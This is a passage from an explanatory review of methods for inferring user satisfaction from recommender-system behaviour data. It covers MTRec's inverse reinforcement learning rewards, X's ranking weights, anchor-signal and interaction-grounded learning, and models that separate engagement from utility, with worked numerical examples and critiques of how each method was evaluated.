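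IQ-Learn assigns one reward to each action in each state. *MTRec* learns a distribution of rewards instead, because the same clip may please someone one evening and bore them another for reasons missing from the log. Its network estimates ten quantiles of the distribution for each action. For the 10% quantile, for example, training penalises guessing too high nine times as heavily as guessing too low, so the estimate settles at a value with about a tenth of the distribution below it. The average of the ten estimates is Q, and the reward follows by subtraction as before. The recommender still receives one number per action, so the distribution matters only if it makes that number more accurate.

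*MTRec* doesn't rank items by mental reward. The researchers think the reward model knows too little about the details of each item, so they use it to help train an existing recommender:

total loss = click loss + κ × alignment loss.

The click loss is the recommender's original objective, which penalises wrong predictions of clicks. If F is the predicted probability of a positive response, the alignment loss is

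−[r(positive) × F + r(negative) × (1 − F)],

so it pushes F up when a positive response has the higher mental reward and down when it has the lower one. The weight κ does the same job as in the two-clip example.

Suppose users click on an item 80% of the time and κ is 0.2. With the click loss alone, the recommender would predict 80%. If users don't look ahead, the reward gap is 1.39, and adding the alignment loss raises the prediction to about 84%. Likewise, the prediction for an item that users click on 20% of the time falls to about 16%. The predictions become more extreme, but the items stay in the same order. With the gap of −0.41 from the last row of the earlier table, the prediction falls from 80% to about 79%. Here the mental reward can change the ranking, but only if two items were nearly tied.

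For recommenders that already use reinforcement learning, the researchers simply add κ times the mental reward to the platform's own reward at each step.

### What the tests measured

The researchers first added mental rewards to eight existing recommendation models and tested them on Amazon reviews of books and electronics. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, rose for every model on both datasets, by 0.0003 to 0.0146. The other measure, an estimate of how well a model would perform live, rose much more. For the DIN model, it went from 0.60 to 0.87 on electronics and from 2.13 to 3.22 on books. But this estimate is highest for models that give a high probability to long sequences of user activity, so it forecasts engagement. Learning a distribution instead of a single reward improved the estimate in 15 of 16 comparisons and AUC in 12.

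The behaviour recorded in these datasets is writing a review, and the models had to predict whether a shopper would write one. Amazon reviewers also give star ratings, which measure satisfaction imperfectly but better than the mere existence of a review does. The researchers could have compared these ratings with the inferred rewards, but they report no such comparison. They say that a direct evaluation is "almost impossible" because nobody has labels for users' true mental rewards.

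They offer indirect evidence instead. On the books data, the average inferred reward falls over a user's first ten actions, which they interpret as users getting tired. Fatigue would make sense for ten videos watched in a row, but ten book reviews from a dataset that covers 18 years could be months apart.

The second set of tests used Virtual Taobao, the shopping simulator described earlier as VirtualTB. The researchers learned mental rewards from 100,000 simulated sessions, then trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms with κ at 0.2. Average click-through rates rose by 25% and 29%:

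| Algorithm | Simulator's reward only | With mental reward added |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.5435 | 0.678 |
| SAC | 0.7055 | 0.909 |

These are large improvements, but the researchers had kept only sessions with a click-through rate above 0.5. A reward that explains behaviour in these sessions will probably favour clicking, and the researchers then judged the algorithms by the number of clicks they received. The result would therefore look much the same whether or not the reward captured anything about satisfaction.

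The live test took place on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Adding the alignment loss to the platform's recommender increased average viewing time by about 7% over seven days, a substantial rise at that scale. This is the only result from real people using the system. The researchers argue that users watched more because the recommendations suited them better.

That may well be true, but viewing time is itself a measure of engagement. In the two-clip example, people spent longer on the clip that far fewer of them judged worth their time. The comparison also favoured the new system, because the old one had learned only from clicks. A recommender trained directly on viewing time might have done as well without any theory of mental rewards. A survey of the users in each group would have been more informative, and the researchers say they plan large-scale human studies.

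### Do low rewards reveal regret?

The researchers also found that their model gave low rewards to a sizeable share of the actions users had taken, though they had expected these rewards to be fairly high. They see this as a sign that people's actions don't always match their preferences, as when someone clicks on an attractive headline but dislikes the article. They also see it as indirect support for the model.

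The model would assign low rewards to some choices even if users never regretted anything. Suppose a user clicks 80% of the time and skips 20% of the time. If the user doesn't look ahead, the softmax formula gives each skip a reward 1.39 lower than a click. The user does lose out if the skips are mistakes, but skipping was the right choice if the user knew something that the log doesn't record.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an exact result for the second possibility. If users choose the option with the highest sum of reward and hidden Gumbel bonus, the average sum for the chosen option is the same whichever option it is. In the example, if skipping has a reward of zero and the bonuses average zero overall, the user gets a reward of 1.39 and an average bonus of 0.22 when clicking, and a reward of zero and an average bonus of 1.61 when skipping. Both total 1.61,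 so on average this user is just as happy with the unlikely choices as with the likely ones.

The overall level of the inferred rewards doesn't show how satisfied users are. In IQ-Learn's objective for logged data, adding a constant to every Q-value changes only the penalty on large rewards. With a discount factor below 1, the constant that minimizes this penalty makes the rewards of the logged actions average zero. The average would therefore be zero for both a delighted group of users and a miserable one, and some of the actions chosen by each group would have negative rewards. *MTRec*'s published version of the penalty omits the discount factor, so nothing determines the level.

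In the headline example, disappointing readers can raise an article's inferred reward. Suppose a headline attracts clicks 80% of the time, but the article leaves readers less interested in whatever comes next, so that V is 1 lower after clicking than after skipping. The inferred reward of clicking is then 2.29 above that of skipping, as in the first row of the earlier table, instead of the 1.39 it would be if V were the same after both. The formula assumes that readers knew the consequences when they clicked, so a worse outcome afterward implies a higher reward for the article itself. Disappointment does lower the inferred reward of similar stories that the reader later skips, but not the reward of the story that caused it.

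A reader who is misled by a headline doesn't yet know what they will like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues more generally that people whose behaviour researchers record are often still learning, and so make poor choices at first. Its example is a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like. An observer who allows for this can give less weight to early choices. That seems a better way to look for regret than treating every click as an informed decision, though it requires some account of how people learn.

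### Rewards, rankings and beliefs in 2026

Some of the newest recommenders that use inverse reinforcement learning leave out the look-ahead. In *GraphRAG-IRL*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn a reward from each user's sequence of positive responses, using a training loss they describe as both a standard ranking loss and a single-step form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Combined with information about similar users and related items, this reward improved ranking accuracy over conventional models by 15.7% on MovieLens, a film-ratings dataset, and by 16.6% on KuaiRand, a dataset of short-video logs. A positive response on MovieLens is a rating of at least four stars, so the reward reflects films that people said they liked, whereas on KuaiRand it is a click. The mathematics is the same for both datasets, so the MovieLens reward is closer to user value only because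 ratings are better evidence of that value than clicks.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) shows how to put confidence intervals around estimates derived from inferred rewards, such as how well users would do if the available options changed. Bibaut works at Netflix, which could use such estimates. The intervals account for limited data, but they assume that users' behaviour follows the softmax model.

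Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, object that methods like *MTRec* produce numbers that don't explain why people act as they do. In their system, a language model reads a record of someone's Amazon shopping, including the alternatives on each page, writes down beliefs that would explain each choice, and combines these into a description of the shopper. The records come from a dataset that also contains interviews, personality tests and surveys of the same people, so the researchers could check the descriptions against what shoppers said about themselves. In tasks such as predicting people's attitudes to shopping, descriptions inferred from behaviour did at least as well as those based on interviews. *MTRec* has had no comparable check. But knowing what kind of shopper someone is doesn't reveal whether they were glad of a particular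 purchase, which the tests didn't measure.

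## How do other methods get from behavioural data to user value?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually works with one kind of response, such as a click. But people on a social network can also like, reply, share, mute and report, and these actions aren't equally good evidence that they value a post. The usual approach, which X uses, is to predict each action and add up the predictions with weights that engineers choose.

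### What a set of weights takes for granted

Twitter published the weights behind its feed in April 2023 and, as X, published a new set on 13 August 2026. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists the 2023 weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists most of the August weights, and Mick lists some of the weights in use by early December.

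| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | no figure |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | no figure |
| Reply between people who follow each other | no figure | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | no figure | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" and similar feedback | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Even the 2023 column is uncertain. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cites a reading that valued a reply at 27 reposts, not 13.5. Both figures may be right, since the Knight First Amendment Institute noticed that Twitter had updated the file once after releasing it.

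Changes of this size can reorder a feed. For example, a hypothetical user might have a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 5% chance of liking post B and a 2% chance of replying to it. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.235 and B scores 0.295, so B ranks first. With the August 2026 weights, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.125, so A ranks first.

Better machine learning hasn't removed the need to choose the weights. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai quotes X's boast that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, but the weights are still numbers in a configuration file.

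The weights are also hard to interpret. They multiply probabilities, not counts, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, according to a correction from X's engineers that Antipov summarises. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report gains 0.05 from the possible like and loses about 0.02 from the possible report. After the August release, many readers divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's engineers added the correction the next day.

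That fairly explains why one report doesn't sink a post, but if the forecasts are accurate, ranking by this score can lose up to 468 expected likes for each expected report it avoids. Perhaps X's engineers think a report is that bad, or perhaps they chose a large number so that a rare signal would have some effect. A reader of the code can't tell which, because the same number could serve either purpose.

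Viewing time has a price too. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, each predicted second spent on a post adds 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a certain like. If a like were the same thing as a considered verdict of "worth it", κ in the two-clip example would be about 2.1 minutes, just enough to put clip B on top. (The blogger warns that this is only arithmetic on the coefficients, since the result also depends on how the model scales its predictions.)

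Using a fixed weight also assumes that an action is worth the same wherever it occurs, and X has been adding exceptions. A reply between people who follow each other has four times the usual weight. In November, X began labelling posts that fish for replies, and according to its description of the label, predicted replies to these posts don't count towards their rank. Mick thinks this rule is probably live but couldn't confirm it from the public code.

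Engineers can keep adding exceptions, but they have to think of each one themselves. A plain weighted sum also can't capture that a click means something different when it is followed by a like than when it is followed by a complaint, or that one person shares what they love while another shares what they hate. The anchor method addresses combinations of actions, and interaction-grounded learning addresses differences between people.

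### One button as an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) treat value much as psychologists treat intelligence, as something they can't observe directly but can estimate from what they do observe. In their model, V is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and an item's score is the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did. The designer supplies a graph showing which actions depend on which, and an *anchor signal*, one action whose relation to value the designer assumes is known. The designer doesn't choose weights for likes or replies.

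Milli and colleagues tried this on Twitter notifications that tell users when someone they follow tweets after a long silence. People can open such a notification from their phone's home screen or click on it in a tab inside the app. They can then like the tweet, reply, retweet it, watch a video or linger. In the tab they can also press "See less often", which Milli and colleagues use as the anchor, assuming that nobody ever presses it on a notification they value. They rejected likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

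The graph has an arrow from clicking to replying because people must click before they can reply. It also has arrows from V to every action except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many unrelated reasons.

The method needs three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else the user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and unvalued items.
- Pressing the button doesn't affect any other action in the graph. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing people do with an item.
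- Once someone has pressed it, knowing whether they clicked or opened the notification first adds nothing about whether they valued it.

The argument that these assumptions are enough starts with any combination of other actions, such as "clicked and liked". The researchers can count in the log how many items with that combination received a "See less often" and how many didn't. They don't know how many of those items users valued and how many they didn't. If they know how often people press the button on valued and on unvalued items, they have two equations in two unknowns, and the assumption that the two press rates differ guarantees a unique solution. Because the button affects nothing else, its press rate depends only on value and on the few actions with arrows pointing to the button. The remaining assumption lets the researchers work out those press rates without observing value.

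An invented example shows the matrix step. Out of 10,000 notifications, people click on 4,000. They press "See less often" on 100, including 56 they had clicked on. Assume, as Milli and colleagues do, that before looking at any behaviour each item has a 0.5 chance of being valued. All 100 presses must then fall on the 5,000 unvalued notifications, a rate of 2%. Let u be the number of clicked notifications that users didn't value, and v the number they did:

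56 = 0.02u + 0v

3,944 = 0.98u + 1v

The four coefficients form the matrix of press rates, and inverting it gives u = 2,800 and v = 1,200. A click would then imply value with probability 0.30, below the starting value of 0.5, as if clicking were a sign that people disliked the notification.

The 2% rate is too low for clicked notifications, because people often have to read a tweet before they know they want fewer like it, so they press "See less often" more often after clicking. Suppose they press it on 4% of the unvalued notifications they click. Then u = 56/0.04 = 1,400, v = 2,600, and the probability that a clicked notification was valued rises to 0.65. If people also liked 500 of the clicked notifications and pressed "See less often" on two of those, then 2/0.04 = 50 of the 500 were unvalued, so a like after a click implies value with probability 0.90.

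### Three days of notifications

Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data on how Twitter's users responded to these notifications. The simplest version, which had no arrows between actions, gave impossible answers, such as a probability of −1.19 for value given a click. By the arithmetic above, that would mean people who clicked also pressed "See less often" about 4.4 times as often as average.

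They then added arrows wherever one action was technically required for another, and later two more, from clicking and opening to "See less often". The last two arrows changed the results a great deal:

| Action | Probability of value without the two arrows | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Click in the tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch a video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
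| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Like | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger for over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quote the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the arrows, everything in the table counts as evidence of value, whereas most actions counted against it without them. The order looks mostly sensible.

The model also captured a pattern that a weighted sum would miss. When a user opened a notification from the home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability of value was 0.906. When the user spent a long time in the app after a click in the tab, it was 0.641, no higher than for a click alone. People in the tab were already using Twitter, so the notification probably doesn't explain why they stayed.

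Two of the results look doubtful. The model rates quoting a tweet as certain proof of value, which implies that practically nobody in the data both quoted a tweet and pressed "See less often". But people often quote tweets to mock them, and someone enjoying an argument has no reason to press the button. The model also ranks lingering for 20 seconds above liking, presumably because people who linger rarely press it. It would count them as satisfied even if they were absorbed by something they would rather not have seen and didn't think to press the button.

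Besides the anchor, Milli and colleagues needed to know how often people click on things they don't value, so that they could calculate the press rate after a click. They estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm chose, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. In the invented example, if people click on 28% of random notifications, they must also click on 28% of the 5,000 unvalued ones, which gives the 1,400 clicks. The 56 presses are 4% of those clicks.

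The anchor doesn't affect the estimate for clicks, because the researchers determine how many clicked notifications are unvalued before they calculate the press rate. By the same reasoning, Twitter's 0.652 means roughly that people clicked on random notifications 70% as often as on chosen ones. The anchor matters only for other actions, such as likes and replies. Milli and colleagues call the comparison a heuristic and warn that its main weakness is that an algorithm trained to attract clicks will attract more of them whether or not people value what they find. The method would then overstate how well clicks indicate value, and this error would carry over into the estimates for everything people do after clicking.

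### How to test a measure of value

Papers on recommenders normally report whether a new system increases engagement. Milli and colleagues decline to do this. They built their measure because they think engagement and value differ, so a change in engagement wouldn't show whether the measure captures value.

One approach evaluates measures of value with the handbook that psychologists and educators use to judge tests. The five kinds of evidence it lists include content, meaning whether the data covers what the measure is supposed to capture. A platform that records only clicks probably can't measure value, whatever statistics it uses. Another kind is whether people act for the reasons the designer assumes. Researchers can check this by asking them, and may learn that some people use likes as bookmarks. A measure should also relate to outside variables in the right way. For example, it should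 predict what users say in surveys about the content they value, and it shouldn't vary with the race or sex of a tweet's author. The consequences of using the measure also count as evidence. If a platform ranks by it and more users complain or leave, the designer should revise it.

The remaining kind of evidence is internal structure, meaning whether the parts of the measure relate to each other as theory predicts. A like should be stronger evidence of value than a click, and almost any action should be better evidence than none. Milli and colleagues collected only this kind of evidence, and it is weaker than it looks. They added the two arrows after an earlier graph had failed this test, so the final graph was bound to do better on it. They did have an independent reason to add them, since the logs showed that people pressed the button more often after clicking. But someone who expected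 lingering to be a poor sign of value could have rejected the final graph too.

Twitter could have asked a few thousand people whether they were glad of a notification they had just clicked on, and compared their answers with the estimate of 0.652. The survey would also have directly checked the assumption that people never press "See less often" on something they value.

### When the same click means different things

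The anchor method estimates one meaning for each combination of actions and applies it to everyone. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* that people express themselves too differently for this to work. They cite research in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger users. A fixed weight on clicks would overstate how much older users like what they see, or understate how much younger users do.

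In interaction-grounded learning, the system knows who the user is, chooses an item and observes the user's reaction, but never sees the reward behind it. Inferring the reward requires some assumption about how reactions relate to rewards. Earlier versions assumed that everybody reacts the same way, at least to a given item. The personalised version, IGL-P, lets users differ but assumes that each user expresses satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction in the same way for all content.

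IGL-P guesses from a user's reaction which item they saw. For example, an invented user, Ana, has a feed that shows her ten clips equally often, so each has a 10% chance of being on her screen before she reacts. She saves the two she enjoys, scrolls past the six that bore her, and shares the two she hates with a sarcastic comment. If she scrolls past a clip, it could be any of the six, each with a probability of about 17%. If she saves a clip, it is one of the two she enjoys, and if she shares it, it is one of the two she hates, with a probability of 50% for each clip in the pair.

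The system infers that a user cares about an item, one way or the other, if

P(item | reaction, user) > 2 × P(item | user).

For Ana the threshold is 20%, so saving and sharing pass and scrolling doesn't. The factor of 2 comes from another assumption, that users would be indifferent to more than half of randomly chosen items. A reaction that expresses indifference then rules out less than half of the feed, so it can't more than double the probability of any item. The argument also assumes that each reaction expresses only one attitude for a given user, so it doesn't allow for accidental clicks.

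Nothing described so far reveals that Ana loves the clips she saves and hates the ones she shares. A system with only two possible rewards, satisfied or not, would treat both reactions as satisfaction and show her more of the clips she hates. On production data, Maghakian and colleagues' two-state version did sometimes maximise feedback that was obviously negative. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, an earlier workshop paper by Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, simulated the problem, and its two-state system alternated between pleasing users and annoying them. Users ignore most of what they see, so a strong dislike is about as rare and as informative as a strong like.

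IGL-P therefore needs at least three states, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and another anchor signal to distinguish 1 from −1. This could be a dislike button, provided that satisfied users never press it and dissatisfied users press it at least some of the time. The system gives a reward of 0 to reactions below the threshold. Above the threshold, it gives −1/α if the user pressed dislike and +1 otherwise, where α is the designer's guess at how often dissatisfied users press the button.

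With α at 0.2, a dislike counts as −5. Suppose an item upsets everyone who sees it. If one in five presses dislike, every five people produce one −5 and four +1s, an average of −0.2, so the system learns to avoid the item. If only one in ten presses it, the average is +0.4 and the system learns to recommend the item. The average changes sign at one in six. The designer has to guess only one number instead of a whole set of weights, but the guess has to be reasonably good. In the workshop paper's simulations, IGL-P worked when dissatisfied users pressed dislike only 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. It still learned when dislikes were less common, but it needed more data.

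### IGL-P on Facebook news and live images

Maghakian and colleagues first checked that the method could learn different ways of communicating. They simulated 100 users with a vocabulary of 50 good words and 50 bad words, and had half the users say the opposite of what they meant. The method separated the two kinds of user and the two kinds of word without being told about either.

They then simulated readers of five American news outlets, using reactions to the outlets' Facebook posts from 2016. They compared IGL-P with systems that pursued two rewards modelled on Facebook's history. Facebook had once counted an emoji reaction as worth five likes, and later promoted comments to encourage "meaningful social interactions". The reward for comments reduced dissatisfaction among simulated CBS readers but increased it among those of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. IGL-P served all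 five groups about equally well.

The simulated readers followed IGL-P's assumptions, though, and the researchers relied partly on the same reaction counts to decide which posts had pleased those readers. The researchers also used the angry emoji as the anchor. A reader who presses it under a report of an injustice may be angry about the injustice but glad to see the report, and IGL-P would learn to keep such reports away from them.

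The production test used data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The benchmark was the existing system, whose reward engineers had designed by hand. A ratio of 1 means no change from it, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |
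| Two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |

The two-state version raised dislikes by about a third, so the case for a third state is strong. The three-state version is harder to judge because all three of its intervals include 1. Maghakian and colleagues call it "equivalent" to the hand-designed reward beside the results, which is more accurate than the claim in their discussion that it outperforms that reward. Equivalence would still be useful, since IGL-P matched weights that engineers normally refine through long trial and error.

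In data from other dates, the three-state version received about 8% fewer dislikes than the benchmark, while a system trained only on clicks received 31% more. The three-state version also received slightly more clicks than the click-trained system.

These comparisons count every like as good and every dislike as bad, regardless of who gave it. IGL-P assumes that people use these signals differently, so totals across all users can't show whether it interpreted their signals more accurately. As with the Twitter model, the evaluation lacks a survey or some other sign of satisfaction that the system didn't learn from. Each user also gave feedback only once in these tests, so the system could learn how certain kinds of people communicate, but not the habits of any individual.

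*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) presents the first algorithms for this setting with a proven bound on *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best available policy. The bound grows more slowly than the number of recommendations, so the average loss per recommendation shrinks towards zero. Like IGL-P, these algorithms allow the meaning of feedback to vary between users but not between items for the same user. They therefore can't distinguish a user's clicks on recipes they want to cook from the same user's clicks on celebrity gossip out of disbelief. Maghakian and colleagues say that letting the meaning vary freely with both user and item would make the problem intractable, though they hope that some restricted version can be solved.

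## Can behaviour alone tell satisfaction from compulsion?

Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) lists six possible explanations, all of which would produce the same twelve seconds in the log. The person may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught their eye even though they have no preference between the two kinds, wish they had been shown more of the first kind, or think both are a waste of time and want something else. They may have watched it because they hated it. Or they may not have watched it, because their spouse had started talking to them.

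Some of these explanations matter little to a platform with plenty of data. Spouses interrupt all kinds of videos, so the interruptions average out. Impulses create a consistent bias, because the same sort of video tempts the same person repeatedly. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods nevertheless assume that users depart from their best option at random. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, warn that a model built on this assumption may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit really wants to smoke.

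### A session with two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues turn their story about the party host and the potato chips into a model of a single session. In the model, a well-meaning platform measures how long people stay and assumes that longer is better.

The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "system 1" and "system 2", and looks at one item after another. Four numbers describe the session:

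- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- q is the span of interest, the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is moreishness, the chance that an item makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one, whether or not the reflective self wants to stay.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

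At first the reflective self is interested. It wants the first item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, for an average of 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items. Each item is worth v and takes time worth W, so this part of the session has a net value of (v − W)/(1 − q).

Once the reflective self has had enough, the user leaves as soon as the impulsive self lets them. They look at one more item with probability p, a second with probability p², and so on, which adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average. These items are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each still costs W. For the whole session,

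utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected utility isn't negative.

### The same increase in engagement, with opposite effects

Let W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and suppose the platform changes only the moreishness of its content:

| p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|
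| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

At p = 0.9, a session would last 14 items and have a utility of −4, so the user never starts one.

Suppose engineers test a new ranking and find that the average session has grown from 5 items to 6. The ranking may have raised p from 0 to 0.5, in which case users have lost a fifth of their utility. It may instead be showing content that people stay interested in for longer, raising q to 5/6 while p stays at 0. Sessions would then also last 6 items, but utility would rise to 6. Testing the ranking on more people would measure the increase more precisely, but wouldn't show which of these had happened.

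Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness (p) varies, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. This is because sessions get longer as p rises, and the user keeps coming until a visit is worth nothing to them. If a platform raised p gradually, engagement would climb steadily and then vanish when the user went "cold turkey".

This sudden exit depends on the model's assumption that users know how much they get out of a typical visit. Someone who always underestimates how long they will scroll would keep opening the app past p = 5/6. Their sessions would go on getting longer, and they would be worse off than if the app didn't exist.

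More detailed records of session lengths wouldn't solve the problem. They might distinguish the two explanations for the 6-item average, which would produce different mixtures of long and short sessions. But swapping p and q changes neither the average length, which can be written as 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − p) − 1, nor the distribution of lengths. For example, if v = 4, q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session lasts 6 items and has a utility of 14. Swapping p and q gives the same average length but a utility of only 2. A platform that recorded only session lengths couldn't tell these two users apart, however much data it collected.

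### Chips, salad and padding

Engagement is sometimes a good guide to utility, since moreish content can also be better content. Suppose that v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and keep W at 1 and q at 0.8. As p goes from 0 to about 0.55, sessions grow from 5 items to 6.2 and utility grows from 5 to 6.5, so a platform that maximises engagement is helping its users. If the platform keeps raising p, utility falls, reaching zero at p ≈ 0.90, where sessions last 14.5 items. The platform would see nothing unusual at p ≈ 0.55, where further increases start to harm users.

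Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement and utility can diverge without compulsion. If the content that maximises engagement isn't more moreish than the content that is best for the user, it must have a longer span of interest and a lower value per item. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p at zero, switching from content with q = 0.8 and v = 2 to padded content with q = 0.9 and v = 1.3 doubles the session from 5 items to 10 and cuts utility from 5 to 3. The user never stays longer than they mean to, but takes longer to get what they came for.

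If all the available content has low moreishness and roughly equal value, maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising utility. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Their model contains no data from any platform, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the content on YouTube or Instagram is like this.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect platforms to drift towards chips. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier for algorithms to predict, and a system that optimises for predictable behaviour will come to favour them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the easiest way to lengthen sessions would usually be to raise p. Lerman argues for this drift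 from psychology and doesn't measure it, but it would explain how engineers could build a compulsive product without anyone intending to.

### What a platform could learn from other data

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to learn what kind of content it has. The most direct is to ask people after a session how satisfied they were and compare their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is larger than p. If p is larger, satisfaction eventually falls, because an unusually long session is probably one in which the user couldn't stop. A platform that sees satisfaction rise at first and then fall can conclude that its content is valuable but very moreish.

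A platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted 5 items and stayed for 6, then p/(1 − p) = 1 and p = 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted time, though, because people who never visit have none. In the example where better content was also more moreish, the user was best off with about 1.2 unwanted items per session. Because few people answer surveys, the platform would use the answers to work out where engagement can be trusted, then rely on the much more plentiful behavioural data there.

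A platform can also count how many people turn up. Imagine a population in which some people have better things to do than others, so that W is spread evenly between 0.5 and 2, and let v = 2 and q = 0.8 as before:

| p | Visitors' session length | Share who visit | Items viewed per person in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 78% | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 41% | 3.7 |

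An analyst who studies only visitors sees sessions nearly double but misses that total viewing falls by more than a quarter, because the people who would lose most by visiting have stopped coming. The number of visitors is also behavioural data, so behaviour can reveal something about satisfaction, provided that the reflective self controls the decision to visit.

Design changes can serve as experiments. A reminder to take a break is like an item with no value and no moreishness that doesn't change the user's interest. Suppose p = 0.8, with v, q and W as in the first table, so that sessions last 9 items and have a utility of 1. If every tenth item becomes a break, sessions shorten to 8.1 items and utility rises to 1.9. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks would lower utility from 5 to 4.4. So if many people leave at the first break, they were probably staying because of compulsion.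 Autoplay works in the opposite direction, so if turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

The number of options on the screen also matters. Having to choose interrupts the impulsive self, but each thumbnail is another chance to tempt it. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the user, at least one of five will do so 67% of the time. A platform that picks the number of options by testing for engagement will therefore tend to show too many, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case in which it shows too few.

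All these inferences require the designer to already have some idea of how a break or a thumbnail affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such conclusions can't come from data alone.

### Whether people come back

The table of visitors records only whether a person uses the platform. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues at Meta (2024) find this too crude and model how often a person visits, which can rise and fall with their experience. They expect a worthwhile session to increase someone's chance of returning for a long time afterwards, and one that only leaves them wanting more to bring them back soon or not at all.

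They represent this with a *Hawkes process*, a model of events that make further events more likely, which seismologists use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate at which a user opens the app at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))],

where the sum runs over all past visits t′. The user's base rate is μ. Each visit adds two boosts, one from moreishness (α₁) and one from utility (α₂), and each α is the average number of extra visits that the boost will directly trigger. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast the boosts fade, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger, so moreishness fades faster.

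The main tests use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If the unit of time is a day, the moreish boost halves about every 4 hours and the utility boost about every 17 hours. Within a day, 98% of the visits that moreishness triggers have occurred, compared with 63% of those that utility triggers. Two sessions that lead to the same number of return visits could therefore look different in the log because those visits happen at different times.

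The method describes each item by a list of numbers, assumed to be known, and each user by two unknown lists, one for moreishness and one for utility, to find out which items produce which boost. The better a session's items match one of the user's lists, the larger the corresponding boost. Agarwal and colleagues prove that both lists can be recovered from enough data. A sum of two exponentials with different decay rates can be separated in only one way, and once the decay rates are known, variation in what the user sees shows which items contribute to which boost.

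The proof requires that the two decay rates differ, that the content varies enough, and that what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. Most real recommenders don't meet the last condition because they update the feed after every visit.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data generated from the model itself. Each simulated session had one to six items, picked at random from a stock of 1,000. The estimates became accurate as the data grew, but the test that compared different decay rates used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help if those people also have similar reasons for their behaviour.

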